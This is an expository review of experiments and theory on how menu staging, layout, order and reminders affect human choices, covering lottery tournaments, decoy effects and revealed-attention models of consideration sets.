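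The 111 participants came from an online pool run by Vanderbilt University, and their average age was 48. Each person completed one task in each of three formats, in random order:

- All at once: the person saw all sixteen lotteries and chose one.
- Running favourite: the person chose from four lotteries, then from that choice and three new ones, and so on for five rounds.
- Tournament: the person chose one lottery from each of four groups of four, then chose among the four winners.

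Besedeš and colleagues call the running-favourite format "sequential elimination". They randomised the order of the lotteries and altered the odds slightly between tasks, and no participant reported noticing that the tasks were similar.

| Format | Chose the best lottery | Average loss in the chance of winning | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 23% | 14 percentage points | 89 seconds |
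| Running favourite | 25% | 14 percentage points | 124 seconds |
| Tournament | 36% | 12 percentage points | 142 seconds |

People chose the best lottery significantly more often in the tournament than in either of the other formats, which did not differ significantly from each other. If people had a fixed preference and evaluated every lottery fully and accurately, they would always choose the best one, whatever the format. The results also count against a milder theory, that people misjudge some lotteries but make the same misjudgements throughout, because they would then do equally well in all three formats.

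Besedeš and colleagues think that smaller groups make choosing easier, but that in the running-favourite format, people cling to the lottery they have already picked. Their evidence for the first point is that people chose the best available lottery 47% of the time from groups of four, against 23% from all sixteen. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone choosing at random would be right 25% of the time with four lotteries and only 6% of the time with sixteen.

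Besedeš and colleagues also considered whether independent mistakes in each round could explain the results. In the tournament, people have to choose correctly twice to end up with the best lottery. In the running-favourite format, they have to pick it when it appears and then keep it in every later round, which can take five correct choices. If mistakes are independent and people are right 48% of the time in each round of the tournament, they should find the best lottery 23% of the time. In the running-favourite format, where people were right 46% of the time, they should find it 16% of the time. People did better than this in both formats, so the researchers conclude that independent mistakes don't fully explain the results.

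However, this calculation uses the average success rate over all rounds, including those without the best of the sixteen lotteries. Rounds that contain it may be easier. Suppose that, in the constant ratio model, the best lottery has a weight of 4.5 and the other fifteen have a weight of 1 each. A person then chooses the best lottery 23% of the time from all sixteen, as the participants did, and 60% of the time from any group of four that contains it. She finds it 36% of the time in the tournament and 26% of the time with a running favourite, almost exactly as in the experiment. The close match is partly luck, because the other finalists in a real tournament are better than average, which should lower the prediction. Still, noise could produce much of the tournament's advantage even if people considered every lottery and felt no attachment to their earlier choices.

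The individual rounds give more direct evidence of attachment. Besedeš and colleagues estimated how a lottery's chance of being chosen depended on its odds and on whether the person had picked it in the previous round. Having been picked had about the same effect as a 10-percentage-point higher chance of paying out, so people were about as likely to keep a lottery that paid out 70% of the time as to switch to a new one that paid out 80%. They may have grown attached to the lottery, wanted to avoid another decision, or wanted to avoid the effort of checking the new ones.

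They may also have repeated a mistake. Suppose someone adds up the cards wrongly and thinks a 70% lottery pays out 80% of the time. She picks it in one round and again in the next because she still believes the wrong total. The estimate uses the true odds, so her repeated error would show up in it as attachment. An experimenter could separate error from attachment by sometimes carrying forward a lottery the computer had picked at random. If people favoured that one too, a persistent misjudgement could not be the reason.

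### People disliked the format that helped them

After the three tasks, participants ranked the formats. The computer then eliminated one format at random, and each person did a fourth task in whichever of the remaining two they had ranked higher, which gave them a reason to rank honestly. Of the 111 participants, 59 ranked choosing all at once first, 29 the running favourite and 23 the tournament, while 56 participants ranked the tournament last.

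People who benefited from the tournament were no keener on it. Thirty participants did better in the tournament than in both other formats, but only 17% of them ranked it first, while 73% preferred to choose all at once. Saving time doesn't seem to explain this, because those who needed relatively little extra time for the tournament were about as likely to prefer choosing all at once as those who needed more. The mental effort of making five decisions might explain why the tournament was unpopular in general. But it can't easily explain why choosing all at once was more popular among people who did best in the tournament (73%) than among people who did best when choosing all at once (62%).

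Besedeš and colleagues suggest that people are bad at judging the quality of their own decisions. After each task, participants learned whether they had won, but this was little help in judging their choices, because even the best lottery loses about one time in five and a mediocre one often wins.

### A follow-up with students

Schneider, Deck and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Choice Architectures*, repeated two of the formats with 120 students at a private university in California, using a $20 prize. This time the tournament made little difference. The best lottery was chosen by 91 students (76%) in the tournament and by 89 (74%) when they saw all sixteen at once. The tournament took more than twice as long, with a median of 172 seconds compared with 79.

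The students were far more accurate than the online participants, which may be why they had less to gain. The simple noise calculation predicts that 74% accuracy with all sixteen lotteries will rise to 87% in the tournament, well above the actual figure, probably because it assumes that the other fifteen lotteries are equally tempting. When an accurate person makes a mistake, it is usually to choose the second-best lottery, which the best one usually has to beat at some stage of a tournament anyway.

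Schneider and colleagues also gave the students a cognitive reflection test, made up of questions with tempting wrong answers. The table shows how often students with low, medium and high scores chose the best lottery.

| Test score | Students | All at once | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42 | 62% | 55% |
| Medium | 38 | 74% | 84% |
| High | 40 | 88% | 90% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the medium group chose lotteries with a significantly better average rank in the tournament. The low group's lower accuracy in the tournament amounts to a difference of three students.

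Schneider and colleagues show how someone could do worse with smaller groups. Each choice is easier, but she has to be right twice. If she picks the best of four with probability p, she succeeds in the tournament with probability p², so the tournament helps only if p² is higher than her success rate with all sixteen at once. For the low scorers, p is about 74%, which gives 55% after two rounds, compared with 62% for a single choice. The model estimates a separate error rate for each group and menu size, so it would fit almost any results. A better check is the students' actual error rate in the groups of four that contained the best lottery, which was 26%, 7% and 5% for low, medium and high scorers, close to the model's 26%, 8% and 5%. The model is therefore a reasonable account of how staging could hurt some people, though the data don't establish that it did.

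Students did worse when the menu was broken into single lotteries. In other tasks, they rated how happy each lottery would make them and received the one they rated highest. They ended up with the best lottery 72% of the time when they rated all sixteen on one page, but only 59% when they saw them one by one. When they put a price on each lottery instead, the figures were 68% and 52%. Students who see one lottery at a time have to remember how they judged the earlier ones, and they can't compare two lotteries directly.

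### More time or a better procedure

In both experiments, people spent longer on the tournament than on choosing all at once, so the tournament may have helped the online participants simply by slowing them down. Guan (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Cognitive Limitations*, registered a trial that controls for this, but for a different procedure, in which people discard options one by one until one is left.

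This procedure could protect people from their limited attention. Suppose a person notices only some of the remaining options at each step, but always at least two, and discards the worst of those she notices. Her favourite always survives to the end, because whenever she notices it, she also notices something she likes less. If she instead picks directly from the menu, she takes the best option she notices and may miss her favourite. The argument assumes that she compares options accurately. If she sometimes makes mistakes, each step at which she notices her favourite adds to the risk that she discards it.

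The plan was to assign 600 people at random to three groups. People in the first group discard options by clicking on them, which moves the options to a "Trash" box, and can take options back before submitting a choice. People in the second group click on every option to show that they have examined it, then choose one. People in the third group choose directly but must spend at least 35 seconds on each problem, the average time people in a pilot took to discard options. If discarding improves choices only because it takes longer, the third group should do as well as the first.

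However, someone could choose in five seconds and spend the other thirty waiting without thinking about the choice. Guan therefore also planned to measure the time until a person's last click on any option, which gives some idea of how long they were still deciding.

Each person faces 24 problems with eleven lotteries apiece, shown in random order. Each lottery has two equally likely prizes, and because people differ in how much risk they will accept, most of the problems have no single right answer. Guan therefore tests whether a person's choices are consistent, meaning that some fixed preference could have produced all of them, rather than whether they are accurate. Someone who always picks the safest lottery because it is easy to spot is perfectly consistent, even if she would prefer a riskier one on reflection. If discarding options made people use a simple rule like this, they would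 become more consistent without necessarily choosing better.

The trial mainly compares the first two groups, among people who score in the lower half on an intelligence test. With about 100 such people in each group, it has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of consistent people from 41% to 60%. It could easily miss a smaller improvement, so a null result would not show that the procedure makes no difference. The registry lists no results for this trial or for an earlier one, *Decision-making Procedures, Rational Choice and Welfare* (Guan, 2020), which finished in June 2020 with 253 participants. The earlier trial compared discarding with examining every option, and a third group chose between the two procedures.

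### Does staging reveal how people ordinarily choose?

If a tournament improves someone's choices, it has changed how she chooses. The online participants' success in the tournament is therefore evidence that they do not normally run an equally careful tournament in their heads, but it is much weaker evidence of what they do instead.

People did about as well with the running-favourite format as when they saw everything at once, which makes it a more plausible candidate for how they ordinarily choose. They might already go through the sixteen lotteries one at a time and keep the best so far, but different processes can be equally accurate. In the constant ratio calculation, a person who weighs all sixteen lotteries together finds the best one 23% of the time, and a person who has to keep a running favourite finds it 26% of the time. An experiment with 111 people could not reliably detect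 a difference that small.

People's mistakes would be more informative than their overall accuracy. In the same calculation, the best lottery is the final choice 60% of the time if it first appears in the last round of the running-favourite format, but only 8% if it appears in the first, because it must then survive five rounds. Attachment to earlier choices would reduce this gap or even reverse it. If people naturally keep a running favourite when they see all the lotteries at once, the best lottery's place on the screen should affect their choices in a similar way to its round in the imposed format. If its place makes no difference, they are probably doing something else. Besedeš and colleagues randomised the order of the lotteries, so data like theirs could support this comparison if people read the screen in a predictable order.

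To separate noise from limited attention, an experimenter could make the best option much better than the rest. Someone who considers every option but judges imprecisely should then almost always choose it, whether the options appear all at once or in stages. Someone who considers only the first few options on a long page would still miss it near the bottom, but would find it if the experimenter divided the page into small groups. If staging still helped, noise would therefore be a poor explanation.

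## The same options with attributes laid out or emphasised differently

Dividing a menu into stages controls which options people can compare at one time. A designer can also influence comparisons while every option stays in view, by putting two options side by side, lining up their prices or pointing out one feature. In experiments on this, each option usually has a few attributes, such as an apartment's size and location. Someone with a fixed preference who takes in all the attributes should choose the same apartment however the page arranges them.

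### The attraction effect

Suppose apartment X scores 2.5 for size and 3.5 for location, while apartment Y scores 3.5 for size and 2.5 for location. Someone who cares equally about both attributes has no reason to prefer either apartment. A third apartment, D, scores 2.25 for size and 3.25 for location. X dominates D, meaning X is better on both attributes, but Y does not, because D has a better location than Y. Few people choose D, yet adding it to the menu often makes people more likely to choose X over Y. This is called the attraction effect. D is the decoy, X the target and Y the competitor. A decoy that scored 3.25 for size and 2.25 for location would make Y the target instead.

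If people choose X 50% of the time from X and Y but 57% of the time when D is added, their choices violate regularity, so no random utility model can explain them.

Researchers usually report the target's relative share, which leaves out choices of the decoy:

relative share = target choices / (target choices + competitor choices).

A relative share above 50% counts as an attraction effect, and one below 50% as a repulsion effect. An attraction effect doesn't have to violate regularity. If 50% of people choose the target, 42% the competitor and 8% the decoy, the relative share is 54%, but the target's share of all choices hasn't risen if 50% chose it before the decoy was added. A stricter test averages the target's share of all choices over two menus, one with X's decoy and one with Y's. Under regularity, this average can't exceed 50%. X's share when its own decoy is present can't exceed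 its share from the pair {X, Y}, the same is true of Y, and the two shares from the pair add up to 100%.

Adding a decoy changes the menu, so the attraction effect alone is not evidence about presentation. Experimenters test the effect of presentation by rearranging the same three options.

### Why the arrangement might matter

In *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, Trueblood, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that people compare two options at a time on one attribute at a time. Each comparison raises the evidence for the better option in proportion to the difference in scores and lowers the evidence for the other by the same amount. The table applies this to the three apartments.

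| Comparison | X (target) | Y (competitor) | D (decoy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y on size | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| X and Y on location | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| X and D on size | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| X and D on location | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Y and D on size | 0 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| Y and D on location | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Total | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

If a person spends equal time on all six comparisons, X and Y tie and there is no attraction effect. Doubling the time she spends comparing X with D raises X's total to 1, so X wins, whereas doubling the time she spends comparing Y with D makes Y win and reverses the effect. In simulations, Trueblood and colleagues produced the attraction effect just by assuming that people spend more time comparing similar options.

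Layout could shift this balance. If people find it easier to compare adjacent options, the attraction effect should be stronger when the target is next to the decoy and weaker when the competitor is between them. People may also compare options on one attribute more readily when the page lines up the values of that attribute. If the page instead groups information by apartment, they may form an overall impression of each one and see the decoy as just a slightly worse apartment.

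### Bars and rectangles

Cataldo and Cohen (2018), in *The comparison process as an account of variation in the attraction, compromise…*, tested the effect of layout using these apartments, with the scores shown as horizontal bars. In one layout, each column held an apartment, with its size above its location. In the other, each column held an attribute, with the bars for the three apartments stacked so that people could compare their lengths. The analysis covered 436 students, who each saw both layouts and made 144 choices, a third of which were designed to test the attraction effect.

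When the columns listed attributes, an apartment's share of choices was 10 percentage points higher with its own decoy on the menu than with its rival's. The difference was only 1 point, and may have been zero, when the columns listed apartments instead.

The layout also affected two related patterns. In the compromise effect, an extreme third option helps one of the original two by making it look like a middle choice. In the similarity effect, a third option that resembles one of the original two and is about as good takes choices from it, which helps the other. Grouping by attribute produced a compromise effect but reversed the similarity effect, while grouping by apartment did the opposite. If one layout had only made people more careless, all the effects should have shrunk towards zero rather than reversed.

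The layout may still have changed what people could perceive as well as what they chose to compare. The target's bars were only 12.5 pixels longer than the decoy's, a difference that is easier to notice when the bars are stacked. Experience also mattered, since the results were weaker among students who saw the attribute layout second.

Evans, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*, studied presentation order instead. Students tried to pick the largest of three rectangles, whose attributes were height and width. The target and competitor had the same area, but one was tall and the other wide. The decoy was a slightly smaller version of the target. The rectangles appeared one at a time, for one second each. In a second experiment, the decoy was equally inferior to both others, so "target" was just a label carried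 over from the first. Each experiment had 50 students. Evans and colleagues also re-analysed a 2015 experiment in which 55 students had seen similar rectangles side by side. The table gives the target's relative share.

| Order | One at a time, decoy resembles target | One at a time, decoy equally inferior to both | Side by side, decoy resembles target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, target, competitor | 56% | 49% | 66% |
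| Competitor, target, decoy | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Target, decoy, competitor | 40% | 39% | 62% |
| Competitor, decoy, target | 62% | 64% | 52% |
| Decoy, competitor, target | 48% | 51% | 37% |
| Target, competitor, decoy | 41% | 41% | 43% |

The two experiments with one rectangle at a time gave nearly the same results, even though the decoy favoured neither rectangle in the second. So most of the apparent attraction and repulsion in them is an advantage for whichever good rectangle appeared later. In the second experiment, students chose the later good rectangle between 59% and 64% of the time when a good rectangle came first, but only about 51% when the decoy did. Evans and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. In their model, the longer a rectangle has been off the screen, the more slowly evidence for it builds up. The model predicted choices better than three simpler rules, though it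 was the best fit for only about half the students in the first experiment.

When the rectangles appeared side by side, students didn't need to remember them, and the effect reversed only in the two orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy. The comparison account predicts this pattern, but a visual illusion could also produce it, if a rectangle looks larger beside a smaller one of the same shape.

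### Twenty-four formats

*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested order and layout together in a much larger experiment. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers collect any data. The experiment used every combination of the six orders, the two layouts and two modes (a table of numbers or a bar graph), which made 24 formats.

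The researchers included mode because earlier studies disagreed about it. In 2014, Shane Frederick and colleagues found no attraction effect when people chose between pictures of fruit with a mouldy apple or bruised orange as the decoy, and they argued that the effect needed numbers. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, also describe the effect as robust when the options are numeric. But other researchers had produced it with bar graphs and rectangles.

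The 2,293 participants were adults in the United States, recruited online. Of these, 1,996 chose from three options and the rest from two. Each person saw only one layout and made 12 hypothetical choices, two each for highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars, with one in each mode. The table shows the target's relative share.

| Order | Bars, grouped by option | Bars, grouped by attribute | Numbers, grouped by option | Numbers, grouped by attribute | All formats |
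|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, target, competitor | 60% | 67% | 68% | 70% | 66% |
| Competitor, target, decoy | 61% | 58% | 64% | 62% | 61% |
| Target, decoy, competitor | 57% | 61% | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| Competitor, decoy, target | 59% | 56% | 64% | 61% | 60% |
| Decoy, competitor, target | 55% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 57% |
| Target, competitor, decoy | 54% | 56% | 58% | 57% | 56% |

People chose the target more often than the competitor in every format, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one. They picked the decoy in about 6% of choices, so the target's share of all choices was roughly 57%, above the 50% limit that regularity sets. A random utility model couldn't explain this even if each format had its own distribution of tastes, because the same limit applies within each format. But in the weakest format the target's share was only about 51%, too close to the limit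 to count as a violation.

Order had the largest influence. The effect was weakest when the competitor separated the target from the decoy, as in the side-by-side rectangles, but this time it did not reverse. Adjacency can't fully explain this, because the target is also next to the decoy in the order competitor, target, decoy, where its share was 61% instead of 66%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that a decoy in first position becomes the baseline for later comparisons, which makes the target look good when it comes next.

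Layout made no overall difference to the target's relative share, which was 60.2% when the page grouped information by option and 60.3% when it grouped information by attribute. With about 11,000 choices in each layout, the experiment should easily have detected a gap as large as Cataldo and Cohen's, which was about 50% against 55% on the same measure. Even the bar graphs, which were very similar to theirs, showed no significant difference. Layout did slightly alter the effect of order, and grouping by attribute gave the target's share an extra boost when the options appeared in the order decoy, target, competitor.

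The length of the experiments may be one reason the results differ. Hasan and colleagues think people who face well over a hundred similar choices may develop shortcuts to save effort, and that these shortcuts may depend on what the layout makes easy. Cataldo and Cohen also showed everyone both layouts and introduced them as two different rental magazines, which may have encouraged people to treat them differently. An experiment that varied the number of choices and whether people saw one layout or both could test these explanations.

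The target's share was 62% with numbers and 58% with bars. This difference is less dependable than the effect of order, because in further analysis it appeared for products borrowed from earlier research but not for the new ones. The borrowed products also produced a stronger attraction effect overall, perhaps because the researchers had picked them for producing it before. The new products had both attributes scored on the same ten-point scale, which lets people compare the two, for example by noticing that a laptop is better on battery life than on portability. Other research by the same group suggests that such comparisons weaken the effect.

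### Coins and coloured boxes

Nobody knows how much weight a person should give to a highlighter's brightness, so these experiments can't show which attributes she neglects. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, solved this with induced values, meaning that the experiment set how much each attribute was worth. Online participants made 80 choices between two options, and one of those choices counted for real money. Option A paid a guaranteed amount, about 40 cents on average, plus a small chance of winning $1 or $2. Option B's value depended on six attributes: the numbers of pennies, nickels and dimes, and the colours of three boxes. To make the colour values easy to remember, each box added 20 cents if it was the colour the participant had said they liked most, 10 cents for the next and nothing for the last.

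Conlon infers attention from how strongly choices respond when an attribute changes. For two attributes k and j that each rise by the same amount,

response to k / response to j = relative preference × relative belief × relative attention.

Relative preference is 1 here, because ten cents is worth the same whether it comes from a dime or a box. Relative belief is also 1 for anyone who knows what the coins and colours are worth, and 74% of the 590 participants later answered every question about these values correctly. Any remaining difference in response is a difference in attention. Attention here means the weight an attribute gets in the decision, which can be zero even if the person looks at it.

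If someone always chose the more valuable option, ten extra cents from any source would change their chance of choosing B by about 13 percentage points. The actual changes were 12.8 points for the certain payment, 9.6 for coins and 4.5 for boxes. The pattern was similar among people who knew all the values. Random slips in adding up the total should weaken the response to every attribute about equally, so they don't explain these differences.

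After 20 choices, most participants began to see a message about one attribute of Option B, such as "Remember, 12 pennies add $0.12!" They had to answer a question confirming that they knew the computer had picked the attribute at random. The message nevertheless increased the response to that attribute by 69%, from 7.4 to 12.5 points. Responses to all the other attributes fell by about 10% in total, which offset three-quarters of the gain because there were many of them. People therefore seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of attention, which the message redirected.

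An economist who ignored attention would misjudge what people valued. The table shows how much participants would seem to such an economist to value ten cents from boxes, as a percentage of ten cents from coins (the true figure is 100%).

| Method | Apparent value of boxes relative to coins |
|---|---|
| No message | 53% |
| Message about a coin | 31% |
| Message about a box | 147% |
| Response to a box with a message about it, compared with response to a coin with a message about it | 110% |

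The last method comes close to the truth because the messages raised attention to boxes and coins to about the same level. An experimenter can check this when the values are known, but usually has to assume it when studying real products.

Drawing attention to an attribute can make people more likely to choose an option even when the news about that attribute is bad. Participants thought on average that they had a 27% chance of winning Option A's lottery, when the real chance was about 10%. Telling them the real chance still made them 5 percentage points more likely to choose A. A message that mentioned the lottery without giving the odds made them 9 points more likely to do so. Learning the odds therefore put people off, but by less than being reminded of the lottery attracted them. Likewise, messages about Option B's attributes made people 2 points more likely to choose B, although the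 messages were no more likely to describe a high value than a low one. Conlon concludes that people tend to leave a neglected attribute out when they add up an option's value, instead of assuming that it has its average value.

The messages may have worked partly by saving effort. Participants who read "A gold top box adds $0.20" didn't have to recall the amount, and people may give more weight to amounts that are easy to use. Conlon accepts that effort could play a part. Lasting learning is harder to argue for. When the message disappeared, the response to its attribute stayed high, at 11.9 points, but when a message about a different attribute replaced it, the response to the first attribute dropped to 6.7 points, almost the same as for people who had never seen a message. If the first message had taught people what a box was worth, they should still have known it after the second one appeared.

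### Which mechanisms survive

Both large experiments show that the way a page presents options affects how people evaluate them. Swapping the positions of the same three products changed what people chose, as did reminding them of something they already knew. It is harder to establish which process caused these changes.

Some theories can explain why a decoy helps the target without pairwise comparisons. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) compares two rules for a person who may overlook some attributes. Under the multiplicative rule, an option gets credit only for attributes on which it ranks first. This rule always satisfies regularity, and a decoy that ranks first on nothing can't help the target. Under the additive rule, an option also gets some credit for second and third place. Adding apartment D moves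 Y to third on location, while X stays first on location and second on size, so X comes out ahead. Limited attention to attributes therefore produces the attraction effect or rules it out, depending on how people combine the attributes.

The additive rule fits the experiments poorly in other respects. With full attention to both attributes, it gives the target 42% of choices, the competitor 33% and the decoy 25%, but people choose the decoy only about 6% of the time. This example has an attraction effect but doesn't violate regularity, because adding the decoy lowers the target's share from 50% to 42%. Basu Mallik and colleagues show that the rule also can't produce the compromise effect.

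The additive rule also doesn't explain why order matters, since moving an apartment across the page doesn't change its rank on size. Learning from the decoy doesn't explain it either. People might conclude that location must be important because two of the three apartments score well on it, but they could conclude that whatever order the apartments appear in. A visual illusion could explain the results for rectangles and perhaps bars, but order mattered about as much when the options were rows or columns of numbers.

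That leaves at least two explanations for the effect of order. People may compare neighbouring options more often, which would explain why the effect is weakest when the competitor is in the middle. Or they may read from one end and judge each option against those they have already seen, which would explain why it matters which end the decoy is at. Both could be true, and final choices alone don't show how much each contributes.

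The evidence that attention drives these comparisons is also mixed. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by two of them in which making some information more visually prominent did not change how people compared the options. The lack of a layout effect also counts against a role for attention, but it doesn't refute pairwise comparison, because people may compare options on one attribute at a time even when the layout makes this slightly less convenient. An experimenter could test this by recording eye movements while varying the order of the options. If adjacency matters because people compare neighbouring options, they should look back and forth between the target and decoy more often when the two are adjacent, and the advantage of adjacency should shrink among trials with the same number of these looks.

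## What final choices alone can show about attention

Most records of choice, such as sales data, contain only what people picked. Economists have worked out what such records can show about attention, mainly by studying how choices change when the menu or prices change. An analyst who assumes nothing about attention can learn nothing about attention or preference from these records.

Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) give a short proof of this well-known result in *Revealed Attentional Interference*. Let ρ(x | S) be the probability that a person chooses option x from menu S, and let μ(T | S) be the probability, under her attention rule, that she considers exactly the options in T.

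1. For every menu S and every option x in it, set μ({x} | S) = ρ(x | S), so that she only ever considers one option.
2. She has to choose the option she considers, so she chooses x with probability ρ(x | S), whatever her preference is.

A customer who orders curry on 60% of days and salad on 40% may notice only the curry on the days she orders it and only the salad on the others. This would explain her choices even if she likes curry least. Differences in what she notices can explain violations of regularity, such as the attraction effect, just as easily.

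People rarely notice only one dish, but ruling out that case isn't enough. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) study a person who considers each option independently of the others and walks away if she considers none. They show that this model also fits any data if the chance of considering an option can differ from menu to menu. Suppose a customer orders salad 20% of the time and curry 60%, and otherwise leaves. She would order this way if she preferred salad and considered it 20% of the time and curry 75% of the time, but also if she preferred curry and considered it 60% of the time and salad 50% of the time.

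### Removing an option she ignored

Any conclusion about preference or attention therefore rests on a restriction on the attention rule. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that a person always considers the same options when she faces the same menu. They write Γ(S) for her consideration set in menu S, and S \ x for the menu without option x. Γ is an attention filter if

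Γ(S \ x) = Γ(S) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

In other words, removing an option she wasn't considering doesn't change what she considers. This condition holds for someone who looks only at the first two dishes on a menu, the three cheapest products or the first page of search results. It also holds for someone who weighs the effort of examining each option against the likely benefit, unless she learns something from which options are available. If she ignored both the soup and the pie, and the soup sells out, she has no new reason to look at the pie. The condition can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing products she hadn't noticed may help her notice others.

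The table shows a customer's orders from four menus, with two explanations that fit them.

| Menu | Order | What she considers if she ranks salad, curry, soup | What she considers if she ranks curry, soup, salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, soup, salad | Curry | Curry, soup | All three |
| Curry, soup | Curry | Both | Both |
| Soup, salad | Soup | Soup | Both |
| Curry, salad | Salad | Both | Salad |

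A diner orders curry from a menu of curry, salad and soup, but orders salad when soup is unavailable. Her consideration set must have changed, because otherwise she would still have ordered curry. Under an attention filter, removing soup can change that set only if she had been considering soup. She ordered curry while considering soup, so she prefers curry to soup. Her choices don't show whether she ranks salad first, second or last.

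The same reasoning also shows when she overlooks something. She prefers curry to soup, so if she orders soup from a menu that includes curry, she can't have considered the curry.

Analysts who ignore attention can get a preference backwards. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket whose first aisle holds two products. A customer prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, but visits only the first aisle. The shop puts C and D there whenever it has them. B is too bulky to share an aisle with D, and A goes there only if space is left. With everything in stock, she buys C. When D sells out, B takes its place and she buys B. When C sells out too, A joins B and she buys A.

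She ranks B above D, and her choices show this even though she never buys B while D is in stock and buys D when only B and D are available. Removing D changed her choice from C to B, which shows that she prefers C to D. Removing C then changed her choice from B to A, which shows that she prefers B to C, and therefore B to D.

To test the theory, an analyst writes x P y if there is a menu from which the person chooses x, but from which she chooses something else once y is gone. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that a complete set of choices fits an attention filter and a strict ranking exactly when P contains no cycle. For example, suppose a customer makes these four choices:

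- From curry, soup and salad, she orders curry.
- From curry and salad, she orders salad.
- From curry, soup and pie, she orders soup.
- From soup and pie, she orders pie.

Removing soup from the menu with salad changes her order, so she must prefer curry to soup. Removing curry from the menu with pie also changes her order, but that implies the opposite preference, so no attention filter can explain both changes.

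The theory infers preferences only from inconsistent choices. Consider a customer who orders curry whenever it is available and salad whenever it is not. Removing a dish she didn't order never changes her choice. She may be picking her favourite from the whole menu, or she may consider only the dish she orders. Because her consistent choices fit both explanations, the theory cannot infer what she prefers.

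### Attention that varies from day to day

People often choose differently from the same menu, so later models let the consideration set vary. In the published version of their paper, *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014), each option a has a fixed chance γ(a) of entering the consideration set, whatever else is on the menu. The person chooses a if she considers it and doesn't consider anything better:

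p(a, A) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b)), multiplied over all options b in menu A that she prefers to a.

Suppose a customer likes salad best, then curry, then soup. She considers salad 30% of the time, curry 80% and soup 50%. The table shows her orders.

| Menu | Salad | Curry | Soup | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 30% | 56% | 7% | 7% |
| No salad | – | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| No curry | 30% | – | 35% | 35% |
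| No soup | 30% | 56% | – | 14% |

A diner orders curry more often than salad, although she prefers salad. Removing salad from the menu raises curry's share of her orders, but removing curry leaves salad's share unchanged, so she must rank salad higher. Manzini and Mariotti prove that no choice rule other than hers makes the effect of removing an option both one-sided in this way and independent of the rest of the menu.

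An analyst can also work out how often she considers salad from how often she orders nothing. She orders nothing 14% of the time when offered salad and curry, 35% when offered salad and soup, and 10% when offered curry and soup. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.49. Its square root, 0.7, is the chance that she overlooks salad, so she considers it 30% of the time. For this calculation, the analyst needs a record of when she ordered nothing, which sales data usually lack.

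The model always satisfies regularity, so an attraction effect strong enough to violate regularity would refute it. Manzini and Mariotti also note that the model is a special case of random utility, so data that fit it don't show that the variation in choices comes from attention rather than changing tastes.

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *A Random Attention Model*, replace the formula with a weaker restriction called monotonic attention. Removing an option can't make a consideration set less likely if that set didn't include it:

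μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S \ a) whenever a is not in T.

Under this restriction, violations of regularity reveal preferences. Suppose curry's share falls when soup leaves the menu. Curry orders that the customer made without considering soup can't become rarer once soup is gone, so she must sometimes have ordered curry while considering soup. She therefore prefers curry to soup. As with attention filters, the data fit the model as long as these comparisons don't form a cycle.

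Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Overload*, restrict attention to individual options instead. Let φ(a | S) be the probability that the person considers option a, alone or with others, when the menu is S. Attention overload means that an option can't get more attention when it has more competitors:

φ(a | S) ≤ φ(a | T) whenever a is in T and T is part of S.

A diner may consider more dishes in total on a longer menu, even though each dish is less likely to be considered. If she considers four dishes at random from a menu of five, and six at random from a menu of ten, each dish's chance of being considered falls from 80% to 60%.

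Under attention overload, a violation of regularity reveals a preference. Suppose a customer orders curry 20% of the time when the menu has only salad and curry, and 30% when soup is added. If she preferred curry to salad, she would order it from the shorter menu whenever she considered it, so she would be considering it only 20% of the time. To order it 30% of the time from the longer menu, she must consider it at least that often. Attention overload doesn't allow this increase, so she must prefer salad to curry.

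### What each restriction forbids

*Attention Overload* compares the models by imagining two people with a long menu, one who considers every option and another who considers just one. The table applies this comparison to a customer whose menu shrinks but still includes curry. Its last column shows what follows if adding soup to a menu makes her more likely to order curry.

| Restriction | If she considered everything before | If she considered only curry before | If adding soup raises curry's share |
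|---|---|---|---|
| Independent consideration | Still considers everything left | Still considers only curry | The model is wrong |
| Monotonic attention | May now overlook some dishes | Still considers only curry | She prefers curry to soup |
| Attention overload | Still considers everything left | Still considers curry, and may notice others | She prefers some other dish on the shorter menu to curry |

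The following choices, adapted from *Attention Overload*, fit only one of the three restrictions.

| Menu | Salad | Curry | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Salad, curry | 80% | 20% | – |
| Salad, soup | 80% | – | 20% |
| Curry, soup | – | 50% | 50% |

Curry's share falls from 30% to 20% when soup leaves the menu, so under monotonic attention she prefers curry to soup. But soup's share falls by the same amount when curry leaves, so she also prefers soup to curry. This contradiction rules out monotonic attention. Under attention overload, the two falls show only that she prefers salad to both curry and soup, which is consistent.

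The attraction effect can be consistent with monotonic attention but contradict attention overload. Suppose people choose apartments X and Y equally often when these are the only options, but adding either apartment's decoy raises that apartment's share to 57%. Monotonic attention implies only that people prefer each apartment to its decoy, which is true by design. But under attention overload, the rise in X's share implies that people prefer Y to X, and the rise in Y's share implies the opposite.

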